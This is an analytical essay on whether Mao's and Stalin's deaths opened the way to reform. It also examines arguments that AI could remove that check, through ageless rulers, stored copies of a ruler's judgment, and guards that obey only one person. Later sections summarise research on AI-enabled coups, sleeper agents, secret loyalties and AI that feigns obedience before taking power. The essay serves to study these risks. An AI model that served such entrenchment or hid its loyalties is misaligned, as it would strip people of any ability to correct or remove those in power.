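# Mao's death and Deng's reforms as evidence that rulers' deaths open the way to political change

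## What happened after Mao died, and after Stalin

Mao Zedong, who had ruled China since 1949, died in September 1976, and within about two years the leaders of his Party had turned towards the economic reforms that most people now credit to Deng Xiaoping. Some writers on long-term political risk, including the economist Bryan Caplan, cite his death and Joseph Stalin's in the Soviet Union in 1953 as evidence that rulers' deaths allow reform. They suggest that artificial intelligence might one day prevent this by keeping rulers alive or carrying out their wishes for ever.

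A good deal depends on what counts as change. Three political scientists, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, define a regime by its rules, written or not: the rules that settle which group leaders can come from, and who has a say in choosing them and in making policy. A regime in this sense can outlast any one leader. When Islamists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, they hoped to end the secular regime he led. Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over, and the same group went on governing by the same rules. Egypt had a new leader and nothing more. Iran in 1979 went through a regime change: protests drove out the Shah, and a clerical leadership replaced the monarchy, its rules and most of its elite. (The clerics' regime was also an autocracy, so regime change need not mean democracy.)

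In a middle case, liberalization within a regime, the same party or group keeps power but represses people less or gives them more economic freedom. Geddes and colleagues would record that the old regime survived, but the change may matter more than anything else on the list to someone in a labour camp or on a collective farm.

### China from 1976 to 1981

Mao died on 9 September 1976, ten years into the Cultural Revolution, the campaign he had launched against supposed class enemies inside and outside the Party. Students organized as Red Guards had beaten and killed their teachers, and in some cities rival army factions had fought each other. According to *Ghosts of dictatorships past*, Bonnell's (2025) review of two recent histories, the authorities had made some sixteen million young people leave school or university to work alongside peasants. Laflamme (2026) notes in *Keeping The Party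 Going* that wages were lower than in the 1950s and that half the country's iron and steel mills produced almost nothing.

Mao's designated successor was Hua Guofeng, a provincial administrator who had become premier and first vice-chairman of the Party in April 1976. Hua had links to both rival camps in the leadership. The Gang of Four (Mao's widow Jiang Qing, Zhang Chunqiao, Yao Wenyuan and Wang Hongwen) had led the Cultural Revolution and opposed economic reform. All four sat on the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, and Wang and Zhang also belonged to its inner Standing Committee. The other camp consisted of older officials who wanted an end to the upheaval. Deng Xiaoping, the best known of them, had run the government from day to day in 1975. He lost all his posts the same month Hua was promoted, after crowds mourning the late premier Zhou Enlai in Tiananmen Square protested against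 the Four.

On 11 September, two days after Mao's death, Hua sounded out Li Xiannian, a veteran who oversaw finance, and Wang Dongxing, who commanded the elite security unit that would make the arrests. Both were willing but warned him that he needed the army. Li therefore approached the defence minister, Ye Jianying, a general with the standing among soldiers that Hua lacked. According to Laflamme, Ye agreed on 21 September.

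On the evening of 6 October Hua called an urgent Standing Committee meeting in Zhongnanhai, the leaders' compound in Beijing, as a pretext to bring in Wang Hongwen and Zhang. Yao was not on the committee, so the plotters told him that the meeting would vet the proofs of the last volume of Mao's *Selected Works*. Wang Dongxing's men seized each man as he arrived and arrested Jiang Qing at her residence nearby. Only Wang Hongwen fought back, punching and kicking while Hua read out the charges.

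Elsewhere, soldiers detained more than 500 people with ties to the radicals. Shanghai, the radicals' stronghold, stayed surprisingly quiet. But Hua's French biographer Stéphane Malsagne, whose book Laflamme reviews, describes a near-insurrection by leftists in Sichuan that lasted months and led to tens of thousands of deaths. If Malsagne is right, the common description of the coup as bloodless is accurate only for Beijing.

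That night the Politburo made Hua chairman of the Party and of its Military Commission. He was still premier, so he now headed the Party, the army and the government. He favoured trade with the West and material incentives for workers, and university entrance examinations resumed in 1977. But in February 1977 the Party's newspapers printed his side's pledge to uphold whatever Mao had decided and follow whatever he had instructed, soon known as the "Two Whatevers". Hua also kept sending young people to the countryside, nearly two million in 1977 alone.

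Taken literally, the pledge ruled out Deng's return, since Mao had approved his dismissal. But in July 1977 the Central Committee, the body of a few hundred senior members that formally elects the Politburo, restored him as Party vice-chairman, vice-premier and army chief of staff. At the Party congress a month later, Hua declared the Cultural Revolution over, but the delegates reaffirmed its theories and slogans. Party leaders blamed Hua for the reaffirmation in their official account of the period, the *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of Our Party* (1981), available in translation from the Wilson Center. Deng's side wrote the resolution while easing Hua out, which is a reason for caution about its passages on him.

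During 1978 Party members argued in print over whether practice is the sole criterion for testing truth. Accepting that principle would allow officials to judge Mao's policies by their results and drop the ones that had failed. At a work conference in November, the leadership reversed its verdict on the Tiananmen protests of 1976 and called them "completely revolutionary". *Hua Guofeng, Deng Xiaoping, and Reversing the Verdict* (Teiwes and Sun, 2019) shows that Hua took that step while Deng was abroad. The drafters of the 1981 resolution nevertheless accused Hua of obstructing it, and historians still dispute his part in the reforms.

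The Third Plenum, the third full meeting of the Central Committee elected in 1977, followed from 18 to 22 December 1978, with Hua presiding. In the communique, which Beijing Review (2009) reprinted, the committee declared the mass campaign against the Four largely complete and shifted the emphasis of the Party's work to "socialist modernization" from 1979. Its other decisions were more specific:

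- It sent two draft documents on agriculture and the rural communes to the provinces for discussion and trial.
- It cancelled the Party documents that had condemned the Tiananmen protests and launched the 1976 campaign against Deng.
- It corrected the verdicts on several purged leaders, among them Peng Dehuai, the marshal whom Mao had dismissed in 1959 for criticizing the Great Leap Forward.
- It made the economic planner Chen Yun a vice-chairman, brought Hu Yaobang into the Politburo and created a 100-member commission to police Party discipline.
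- It promised members the right to criticize their superiors, up to and including the Standing Committee.

Histories commonly date "reform and opening" from the Third Plenum of December 1978, but many of the changes associated with the phrase came later. Hua stayed on as chairman, and the Central Committee praised Mao as a great Marxist. The leaders who met that November and December banned household contracting in farming, as Teiwes and Sun recount in their book on rural policy after Mao.

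Household contracting eventually broke up collective agriculture. The land remained collective property, but a family took on a plot, delivered an agreed quota to the state and the collective, and kept or sold whatever else it grew. Teiwes and Sun trace two more years of conflict after the ban and date the decisive opening to 1981. By the end of 1983, nearly all farm households farmed under these contracts. Smaller measures had come earlier, when the state raised the prices it paid for crops and local officials restored family plots and allowed village fairs again.

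The special economic zones also took time. These were coastal areas where foreign firms could invest under lighter taxes and looser rules than elsewhere in China. Officials proposed the first two, Shenzhen and Zhuhai, in 1978, and Hua defended the idea at once, according to Laflamme. The government formally set them up in 1980, along with Shantou and Xiamen.

By then Hua was losing power. In September 1980 Zhao Ziyang, a protégé of Deng's, replaced him as premier. In June 1981 the Central Committee "unanimously approved" Hua's request to resign his two chairmanships, according to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Communique of the Sixth Plenary Session of the Eleventh Central Committee* (1981). Hu Yaobang took over the Party and Deng the Military Commission. Hua remained a vice-chairman for a time, kept a seat on the Central Committee until 2002, and was neither imprisoned nor exiled. The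 Four were treated more harshly. A special court tried them in public in the winter of 1980–81 and gave Jiang Qing and Zhang Chunqiao suspended death sentences.

The same June meeting adopted the resolution on Party history, which held Mao chiefly responsible for the Cultural Revolution and described it as the heaviest setback since 1949. But the resolution also judged that "his merits are primary and his errors secondary," in the section that China Daily reprinted as *Comrade Mao Zedong's Historical Role and Mao Zedong Thought* (2007).

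The political limits of Deng's reforms had appeared early. In the weeks around the Third Plenum, people in Beijing put up posters on a wall near the Xidan crossroads, which became known as Democracy Wall. Most of the posters were about private grievances, but some demanded democracy. Deng at first spoke of the wall with approval. In March 1979, however, he laid down four principles that no one was to question: the socialist road, the people's democratic dictatorship, the leadership of the Communist Party, and Marxism-Leninism with Mao Zedong Thought. Police arrested Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had warned in print that Deng could become a new dictator, and a court sentenced him to fifteen years in prison. In December the city authorities closed the wall. The national legislature then removed the right to put up such posters from the constitution. The Party's 1981 resolution, in the Wilson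 Center text, describes that right as an obstacle to "socialist democracy".

Laflamme writes that neither Deng nor Hua envisioned a smaller role for the Party. In the spring of 1989 students and workers filled Tiananmen Square again, this time after the death of Hu Yaobang, whom Party elders had forced from office two years before. Deng still chaired the Military Commission, and he and the other elders sent in the army. On the night of 3–4 June soldiers killed hundreds of people, by some estimates thousands. Fifty years after Mao's death, the Party still governs China alone.

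### The Soviet Union after Stalin

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. A small group of his lieutenants divided up the offices, and the government went on working smoothly, according to Bonnell, who cites Sheila Fitzpatrick's history of the succession. On 27 March they announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, nearly half of everyone in the camps. It favoured people with short sentences, so most political prisoners stayed in the camps. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's longtime chief of secret police and perhaps the foremost advocate of reform in the new leadership, was behind the amnesty. Within weeks he had also banned torture during interrogation and dropped the "Doctors' Plot", an invented case against mostly Jewish physicians. His colleagues feared him, with good reason, and had him arrested on 26 June and shot in December.

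Nikita Khrushchev, who became the Party's first secretary that September, gradually emerged as the dominant leader. In 1954 officials began to review political cases and release some prisoners. On 25 February 1956, in a closed session of the Twentieth Party Congress, Khrushchev denounced Stalin's personality cult and his terror against loyal Communists. Commissions then travelled to the camps and freed most of the remaining political prisoners. The Party began to retreat from the speech almost at once. The historian Joseph Torigian, interviewed in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*, points out that the official Party position later in 1956 was far kinder to Stalin and put his contributions first, much as the Chinese leadership would do for Mao in 1981.

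In November 1956 the Soviet army crushed an uprising in Hungary. In June 1957 most of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to remove Khrushchev on the ground that he was building a new dictatorship, and Torigian, in the Democracy Paradox interview, thinks the evidence supported them. But the security police and the defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, backed Khrushchev, and his opponents lost their posts. The Party kept its monopoly of power until 1990 and fell in 1991, thirty-eight years after Stalin's death. In the five years after each ruler's death, both countries got new leaders and milder rule but kept the same political system.

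| Time since the ruler's death | China (Mao, September 1976) | Soviet Union (Stalin, March 1953) |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | Hua succeeds Mao; arrest of the Gang of Four; Deng back in office; Cultural Revolution declared over | Collective leadership; amnesty for about 1.2 million prisoners; Beria's reforms, arrest and execution |
| Within five years | Third Plenum; special economic zones; household farming permitted; Hua replaced; Party resolution on Mao | Khrushchev's speech on Stalin; release of most political prisoners; Khrushchev's defeat of his rivals |
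| Not at all | One-party rule; ban on organized opposition | One-party rule (until 1990–91); ban on organized opposition (until the late 1980s) |

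## The argument that mortality limits tyranny, and how AI could remove the limit

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), his chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bryan Caplan built a general argument on the aftermath of the two deaths. He asked whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended quickly because such regimes always do, or because of luck. In a totalitarian state, as he defines it, the rulers try to remake the people and control all of life to do so. Authoritarian rulers mainly want to keep power, and Caplan notes that their regimes have often lasted a long time. Totalitarian states are no great danger in the long run if they always end quickly, but if the earlier ones ended by luck, a better-prepared dictator could last much longer.

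Caplan thinks luck had a lot to do with it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and only a crushing military defeat removed him. With a less aggressive foreign policy, which his generals favoured, he would probably have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao were more cautious abroad, and they did rule for life.

Caplan argues that economic failure does not explain why the communist governments reformed, because the timing is wrong. Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their subjects starved (he puts the deaths from Mao's Great Leap Forward at 30 million), and conditions were comparatively good by the time reform began. He thinks the old policies could have continued, but the new leaders "were unwilling to keep paying the price in lives and wealth". These cases show that misery alone need not bring down a dictator, but they leave open how much economic trouble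 influenced the successors, and historians have their own doubts about the Chinese case.

Caplan argues that the successors would be less willing mainly because they could see other countries. People in freer countries were plainly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves, so they lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from its neighbours and falls behind them, until they may be able to remove it at little risk. A totalitarian government therefore has to expose its future leaders to a comparison that will demoralize them. The next leader may then want something else, which is the core of what writers on the subject call the succession problem.

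Caplan thinks the Chinese and Soviet regimes could have tried much harder to solve the problem of succession. Mao could have killed every official he suspected of capitalist sympathies, including Deng. The Soviet Politburo could have considered only hard-liners in 1985. But its leadership was ageing and reliable veterans of the Stalin years were hard to find, so it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms. In this account, Stalin's death led to liberalization within the regime, which ended only after several more successions and nearly four decades.

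In a later post on Econlib, an economics site, Caplan called China "amazingly lucky" to get Deng and not a second Maoist fanatic. He also argued that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, that prospects stay bleak until the founding generation has died off, and that later dictators tend to be milder opportunists. Deng was a veteran of the revolution, so on Caplan's theory he should have been another fanatic. The two claims are compatible but support different forecasts. The first suggests that when one ruler dies, power passes to someone else near the top, who may be no better. The second suggests that reliable improvement comes later, after the whole founding generation has died.

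### Caplan's technologies and his odds

Caplan worries less than many people do about better surveillance because he thinks the danger to the regime lies inside the Party. Surveillance would help root out dissent, but he doubts that it would make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept a whole nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, but the police could not find the secret sceptics among their own superiors.

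Caplan fears inventions that would help a government identify or control those people. Brain scans might expose doubters before they were promoted, and psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. A government could test party members for genes associated with independent thinking, or breed those genes out. Or it could extend the leader's life, so that succession rarely came up. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would both still be in power if medicine had been able to keep them in peak condition.

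The list does not include AI. Caplan posted extracts from the chapter on Econlib in 2005, and the finished version mentions AI only in a footnote replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan thought it highly implausible that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do that.

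He closes with numbers, which he offers as disciplined guesswork. They give his probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for 1,000 years or more:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (everything he knew at the time) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to choose | 3% |
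| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall in the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

His estimate changes by a factor of 250 depending on the number of countries, and by a factor of about three depending on control over genetic screening. He gives no figure for life extension, but he remarks elsewhere in the chapter that if people lived for ever, stable totalitarianism would be "a little more likely", and that it would be madness to make everyone die of old age to prevent it. Although succession is the weak point of totalitarian regimes in his history of the twentieth century, he does not expect ending old age to add much to the danger by itself, and he worries far more about a world in which such regimes have no freer neighbours.

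A more recent guess does focus on AI. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone tries it and a 5% chance that they succeed, which gives about 0.3% over roughly the next century. Caplan's 5% would be about 0.5% a century if spread evenly over ten centuries, so the two guesses are closer than they look. But 80,000 Hours also counts cases in which a dictator entrenches himself in one large country, and it says it is very unsure of all its inputs.

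### A ruler who does not age

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman brought AI into the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Lock-in means that some important feature of society becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it feasible for lock-in to last at least millions of years. It says much less about whether anyone would choose lock-in.

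They list ageing and death among the things that have unsettled governments in the past, and they cite Caplan on the Soviet Union and China. They call the size of the effect unclear, partly because the researcher Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing. Their main point is that the size may stop mattering, because medicine could end human ageing, perhaps with help from AGI, and AI systems do not age.

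Life extension would have prevented Mao's death in 1976, which opened the way to Deng's reforms. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the very long-term future, describes death as a "natural brake" on entrenched values and power in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects AGI to speed up research so much that life extension could remove this brake within decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, puts the likely speed-up at a century of technological progress in ten years or less. Medicine may lag behind, however, since human drug trials are hard to speed up, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note. They would expect a century of progress overall even if medicine did not advance.

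Several rulers have shown an interest in extending life. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, an open microphone picked up Xi Jinping telling Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un that people could soon live to 150, as Semafor reported in *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025). Putin talked of continual organ transplants, which Semafor thought unlikely to work because ageing affects the whole body. Kim's grandfather, Kim Il-Sung, paid for longevity research and took transfusions from young North Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on the same goal, and the result, according to 80,000 Hours, was a yogurt drink.

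A ruler who does not age can still lose power. Khrushchev's colleagues nearly removed him in 1957 for reasons unrelated to his age. Such a ruler can also change his mind. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog, Overcoming Bias, of MacAskill's earlier book, the economist Robin Hanson writes that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values change a great deal, as do those of individual people over a lifetime. Mao's last two years support Hanson's point on a small scale. Deng was running the government in 1975 and had lost every post by April 1976, and Mao was in charge both times.

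MacAskill has two answers. People may one day be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, so a zealot could choose never to doubt again. A ruler could also secure power in stages. A government sure of ten years in power can use them to secure the next twenty, then the forty after that, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Editing beliefs is speculative for human rulers, since it would require a far better understanding of the brain than anyone has. Securing power in stages requires less new technology, but each extension has to succeed before the previous one runs out.

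### A dead ruler's wishes, stored and applied

Hua Guofeng and his allies used the "Two Whatevers" to try to preserve Mao's authority after his death, but Mao could no longer say what he wanted when new situations arose. Party members could therefore argue that his policies should be judged by their results, and the leadership could bring back Deng, whose dismissal Mao had approved.

Finnveden and his co-authors describe in *AGI and Lock-in* how AI could supply the answers a dead ruler can no longer give. They argue that writing preserves too little, since nobody can now work out what the Bible's authors would have thought about dilemmas that new technology creates. A stored mind would preserve much more. It could be a whole-brain emulation, which is a working software copy of a particular person's brain, or an AI system that had spent a long time questioning the ruler about difficult cases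 and could draw on a large archive about his life. Officials would start up the stored mind when a new kind of case arose and ask for its judgment.

Keeping the file intact is the easy part. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage, a majority vote among three independent copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%. Fires and earthquakes can destroy all the copies in one place, so the institution would spread them around the world.

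The harder problem is that an AI system has to learn in order to be useful, and learning might alter its aims. The remedy in *AGI and Lock-in* is to keep going back to the original:

- For an important decision, the institution starts several fresh copies of the stored judge, briefs each one differently and compares the verdicts.
- Less-informed copies question the more experienced ones and look for conclusions that the original would have rejected.
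- If some argument reliably leads the copies astray, the institution keeps them away from it. In the extreme case it halts philosophy, or technological progress altogether.

Caplan's hermit kingdom is again the extreme case, and it has the same drawback. A government that stops learning can survive only if nobody else overtakes it, so Finnveden and his colleagues assume for much of their argument that an institution already dominates the world militarily and economically. MacAskill thinks single countries could do something similar within their borders, but it would last indefinitely only if they also kept a stable share of world power.

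An AI copy of Mao would have been an obstacle in 1977 and 1978, when the leadership restored Deng and reversed the verdict on the 1976 Tiananmen protests. But someone would have had to choose which version of Mao to copy, since his answers about Deng might have differed between early 1975 and April 1976. If the copy could only give opinions, it would also have needed people to enforce them, and the leaders could have ignored it, as Hua had already arrested Mao's widow by then.

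### Guards who cannot change sides

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, deals with enforcement. They point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, all of whom can refuse. One person could replace them with sufficiently advanced AI systems trained to obey only him, and after a successful coup he could replace even his closest allies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, describes two checks on governments that this would weaken. Security forces can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do it, and individual officers can refuse particular orders.

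The arrest of the Gang of Four depended on people who could have refused to cooperate. Li Xiannian, Wang Dongxing or Ye Jianying could have said no or warned the Four, and Wang's men could have refused to seize Mao's widow.

If machines had been in their place, the outcome would have depended on whose orders they followed. Guards built to carry out Mao's wishes might have protected Jiang Qing, or might not, since Mao had also chosen Hua. Guards built to obey the highest office-holder would have followed Hua, the premier and first vice-chairman, who would not have needed to win over Wang or Ye. China would have had the same new leader, with less risk to the plotters, but he would then have been very hard to remove. Such guards would therefore have been a greater threat to Deng's later rise than to the coup. Loyal machines protect whoever commands them at the time, so they continue a dead ruler's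 programme only if they are built to obey his stored wishes.

AI officials would also change Caplan's argument about foreign comparisons. He argues that totalitarian regimes lost confidence because their officials saw how people lived elsewhere. A government staffed by AI that reliably pursued fixed aims could trade with the outside world and copy its inventions without its officials becoming disillusioned. It would no longer have to accept stagnation to prevent doubt, and it might not need the world government on which Caplan's estimate of the risk mostly depends. A living ruler could still have doubts.

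In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill combines these points in a thought experiment. In the 1950s, Stalin uploads his mind, or trains an AI to imitate him closely, and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, MacAskill writes, such a regime could last indefinitely. The example is vivid but perhaps badly chosen. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that copies of a human brain could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness, and Stalin seems especially unsuited to sharing power, even with copies of himself. The risk of such conflict is one reason why the paper prefers purpose-built AI, whose designers could leave out personal ambition.

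### Whether the AI would obey

Both the stored ruler and the incorruptible guards require AI that reliably does what its owner wants. Building such AI is known as the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that developers struggle to make current systems robust against deliberate misuse, and that researchers have already built demonstration "sleeper agents", which hide their true goals until they can act on them.

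Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede the point about the present but argue that a regime bent on permanence would have an easier problem. Human-level systems would be enough, so the regime would not have to control anything far cleverer than people. It could use slow and expensive methods of checking, because a dominant power can forbid its subjects to build faster, less trustworthy rivals. And the AI's aims would only have to be close to the ruler's, since human heirs might share the ruler's aims even less. Only a regime that already dominates the world would have the second advantage. A dictator with strong foreign rivals, as Mao had, would feel the same pressure as everyone else to deploy systems before he fully trusted them.

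They also respond to the idea that failing to control AI would bring back the old instability. If people keep building more capable AI without learning to control it, the likely result, in their view, is a world ruled by misaligned AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply the same reasoning to coups. A plotter might use AI that only appeared obedient, and might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. In either case, no human successor like Hua or Deng would take over. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues on different grounds that autonomous AI is slipping out of states' control, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as others.

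This reply answers the objection only if AI is either fully obedient or powerful enough to take over. AI could spend a long time between those two points, able to run much of a police force but still unreliable enough that a careful dictator would keep human officers around it. Those officers could still defect, and his death would matter roughly as much as a dictator's death does now.

Secret loyalties would give a dictator another reason to be cautious about buying robot guards. *AI-Enabled Coups* devotes much of its attention to this risk, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but follows someone else's orders, most likely those of a senior figure at the company that built it. Training that instills such a loyalty could be very hard to detect. Dictators already have a similar worry about human guards, since the commander of the unit that arrested Mao's widow had been one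 of Mao's own men.

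## Whether Mao's death caused the reforms

People who worry about an ageless Mao assume that he was the obstacle to reform. The best evidence for this comes from his last two years, when he let Deng Xiaoping begin a recovery programme and then stopped it.

### The programme Mao stopped

Joseph Torigian said in his Democracy Paradox interview that by 1975 even Mao understood what a disaster the Cultural Revolution had been, and asked Deng to put the country back together. Deng took over the government's work from the seriously ill Zhou Enlai and began a "Complete Rectification" to clear up the disorder. According to the online 8964 Museum, this angered the pro-Mao "rebel groups", which came under attack. By October, Mao's nephew was reporting to him on Deng's attitude.

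Deng's side set out its ideas in three documents, on general policy, science and industry, which his opponents later circulated as the "three poisonous weeds". Deng probably did not write them alone. Hua Guofeng and Li Xiannian, who would arrest the Gang of Four a year later, may have contributed to them, according to the introduction to *Excerpts from "A Poisonous Weed"* (1977), an abridged translation of the general programme. The programme calls it nonsense to say that a place is doing well at revolution when its production is in a mess. It calls for strict factory rules, a balanced national plan and officials who know their trade. It also quotes Mao constantly, praises his model village of Dazhai and insists on class struggle. These proposals did not include family farming or foreign-owned factories.

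Deng believed he was doing what Mao wanted. When colleagues asked whether he was sure, Torigian says, he told them he was. But Mao came to fear that Deng was going too far, too fast, and undermining the Cultural Revolution's legacy. He purged Deng on 7 April 1976 (the date given in *Post-Mao PRC*, a Shippensburg University course outline). The translation's introduction blames the Gang of Four for the campaign against Deng, while the 8964 Museum says Mao started it. The museum's account is more likely. The political scientist Graeme Gill judges in *Dictators and Leadership* (2019) that Mao held overwhelming power from 1966 until his death, so the Four could press for Deng's dismissal but could hardly have secured it against Mao's wishes.

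Deng was back in office ten months after Mao died, and much of the 1975 programme came back with him, including order in the factories, respect for expertise and imported equipment. He pursued similar policies in both periods, and China was poor in both, but the policies failed while Mao was alive and went ahead after Mao's death. This comparison is unusually clean for political history, and it is strong evidence that Mao had the power to block these policies and used it.

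The comparison is weaker evidence that Mao's death produced the reforms. The Gang of Four had also been removed by the time Deng returned, and their arrest was a separate event that could have failed. The 1975 programme, which Mao had ordered, was meant to repair a planned economy. The comparison cannot show whether Mao was also holding back household farming or the special economic zones.

### Agreement among the survivors

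Deng's side later claimed that he defeated a Maoist Hua at the Third Plenum in December 1978 and launched the reforms. Torigian and the political scientists Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun reject most of this account. Torigian finds that the leaders, including Hua, widely agreed that the Party had to change drastically to save the revolution. He thinks Deng's quarrel with Hua was about who deserved to lead. Deng had commanded armies in the civil war, while Hua had risen during the Cultural Revolution, which the veterans hated.

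Teiwes (2024), in *Understanding Elite Politics Through Relentless Research*, describes the Third Plenum and the work conference before it as a joint project of Hua and Deng. He points out that the plenum's communique never mentions reform, and that opening China to the outside world had been Hua's policy from early in his rule. Wu Nansheng, the first head of the Shenzhen zone, recalled that Hua was the key figure in approving Guangdong's proposals for the zones in April 1979. Gu Mu, an official central to the opening, barely mentioned Hua in his memoirs and later confessed that he had needed to attribute everything to Deng.

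Hua's pledge to uphold whatever Mao had decided also looks less like an attempt to block Deng's return in this account. Teiwes and Sun (2023), in *CCP Ideology, 1976-1980*, date the formal decision to bring Deng back to 6 January 1977, a month before the editorial containing the pledge. The phrase disappeared from the press within eleven days. Teiwes and Sun interpret the pledge as a show of loyalty, meant to keep the country stable while its leaders moved away from Mao's policies.

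The revision can be taken too far. In March 1977 Hua was still urging the Party to "implement Chairman Mao's proletarian revolutionary line", according to the archive's summary of *Hua Guofeng's Speech at the Central Work Conference* (1977). Stuart Schram, a biographer of Mao, thought that Hua was trying to please both wings of the Party with a "grandiose programme of modernization" that China could not pay for and Maoist slogans to disguise it. Teiwes was also reviewing a chronology of Hua's career by Sun, his co-author since the 1990s, who drew partly on interviews with Hua's family, though Teiwes himself advises caution about what relatives say. He does, however, note that a Party historian otherwise sympathetic to Hua criticizes his presumed role in the execution of about fifty political prisoners in early 1977.

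Whether Hua or Deng deserves the credit for the reforms hardly matters to whether Mao's death caused them. If most of the leaders already wanted to abandon Mao's policies, his death removed the man who was stopping them. Had he lived another five years, they would presumably have kept their agreement private, and Hua, who owed his position to Mao, was unlikely to defy him.

But leaders can agree that something has been a disaster without agreeing on what to do next. Torigian declines to call the reforms inevitable, because the leaders disagreed about how far and how fast to go and were often confused. Deng told one interviewer that nobody could really say what socialism was.

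Seeing other countries probably helped China's leaders decide to reform. In the spring of 1978 Gu Mu led a delegation around western Europe, and that autumn Deng visited Japan and Singapore. These trips fit Caplan's argument that contact with richer countries demoralizes a totalitarian elite. But Deng had also made an official visit to Paris in May 1975, and Mao dismissed him within a year. China's leaders may have learned what to copy from their trips, but they still needed permission to copy it.

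### Villagers who did not wait

If the reforms began in the villages, however, China's leaders and the date of Mao's death matter less. Kate Xiao Zhou argues in *How the farmers changed China* (1996) that farmers privatized land, opened markets and started rural industries without direction from Beijing, and that their movement worked because it had no leaders and no ideology.

Some of these changes were under way while Mao was alive. By late 1971 about two-thirds of the villagers in Xinchang, a county in Zhejiang province, were working on their own, often on land that local officials rented to them for a share of the crop. In Jiangsu province, industry's share of rural output grew from 13% in 1970 to 40% in 1976. Pekingnology's *The 1970s-80s Start of China's Rise in Local Rural and Suburban Industries* likewise dates the take-off of rural industry to the Cultural Revolution.

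In *Abandoning Collective Farming and the Effects on Labour*, the sociologist Jonathan Unger tested the idea that a spontaneous movement ended collective farming. In 1983 he interviewed 28 emigrants in Hong Kong who had just come back from long visits to their home villages in eleven provinces. Twenty-six of the villages had switched to family farming by the end of 1982. In 24 of the 28, the interviewees said that officials far above the village had made the decision. Villagers and their local cadres took the initiative in only two, and one of those switched early because people there expected the order anyway. About three-quarters of households were glad of the change, but most had no say in it.

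Twenty-eight villages is a small sample, and villages with relatives in Hong Kong may not have been typical. In some of the poorest provinces, household farming spread ahead of national policy. By 1980, household contracts covered 40% of production teams in Anhui, 50% in Guizhou and 60% in Gansu. Unger agrees that hungry hamlets in Anhui and Guizhou moved first, through secret arrangements that local officials quietly allowed. In his account, national leaders hinted at relaxation without endorsing family farming, while provincial leaders watched one another, guessed where policy was heading and then gave the orders. Teiwes and Sun add in their book on rural policy that Zhao Ziyang, premier from 1980, wanted to cut state spending on agriculture, and that household farming was cheaper for the government.

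Zhou's evidence is strongest on trade and small workshops, and Unger's on the formal break-up of the collectives. Mao's death matters more for the break-up. While he lived, villagers could evade the rules, but the authorities could always start enforcing them again. In Hubei province they harassed 736,000 people between February 1970 and October 1971 in a campaign against graft and speculation, more than half of them for "following the capitalist road". In the mid-1970s, Unger writes, radicals around Mao made teams replace cash crops with cheap grain and stopped families from raising extra pigs and chickens. Zhao Shukai, in *Pluralism powered China's rural reform*, argues that change from below needs open-minded leaders, because villagers under a rigid leadership lack the freedom to create new institutions. If Mao had lived, the black markets would probably have kept growing, but it is hard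 to imagine anyone dissolving the communes, as the government did in the winter of 1982–83.

It is still unclear how much Mao's death affected rural policy. De Saint-Denis (2017), reviewing Teiwes and Sun's *Paradoxes of Post-Mao Rural Reform*, admires the book's evidence on Hua but complains that it leaves readers wondering what difference Mao's death and the fall of the Gang of Four made to agriculture. He suggests that a fuller account of farm policy before 1976 would have helped.

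### If the Gang of Four had won

Mao's death also gave the Four an opportunity, because he had restrained them as well as protected them. He put Deng in charge of the government's work in 1975 and chose Hua over any of them in 1976. In a June 1976 speech attributed to him, Zhang Chunqiao (Chang in the older spelling) called the Tiananmen protests that April a counter-revolutionary incident and discussed how to destroy the trends behind them. Zhang also complained about the "sprouts of capitalism" in the countryside. If Zhang and his allies had arrested Hua in October, instead of Hua arresting them, they would hardly have restored Deng or invited foreign investors into Shenzhen.

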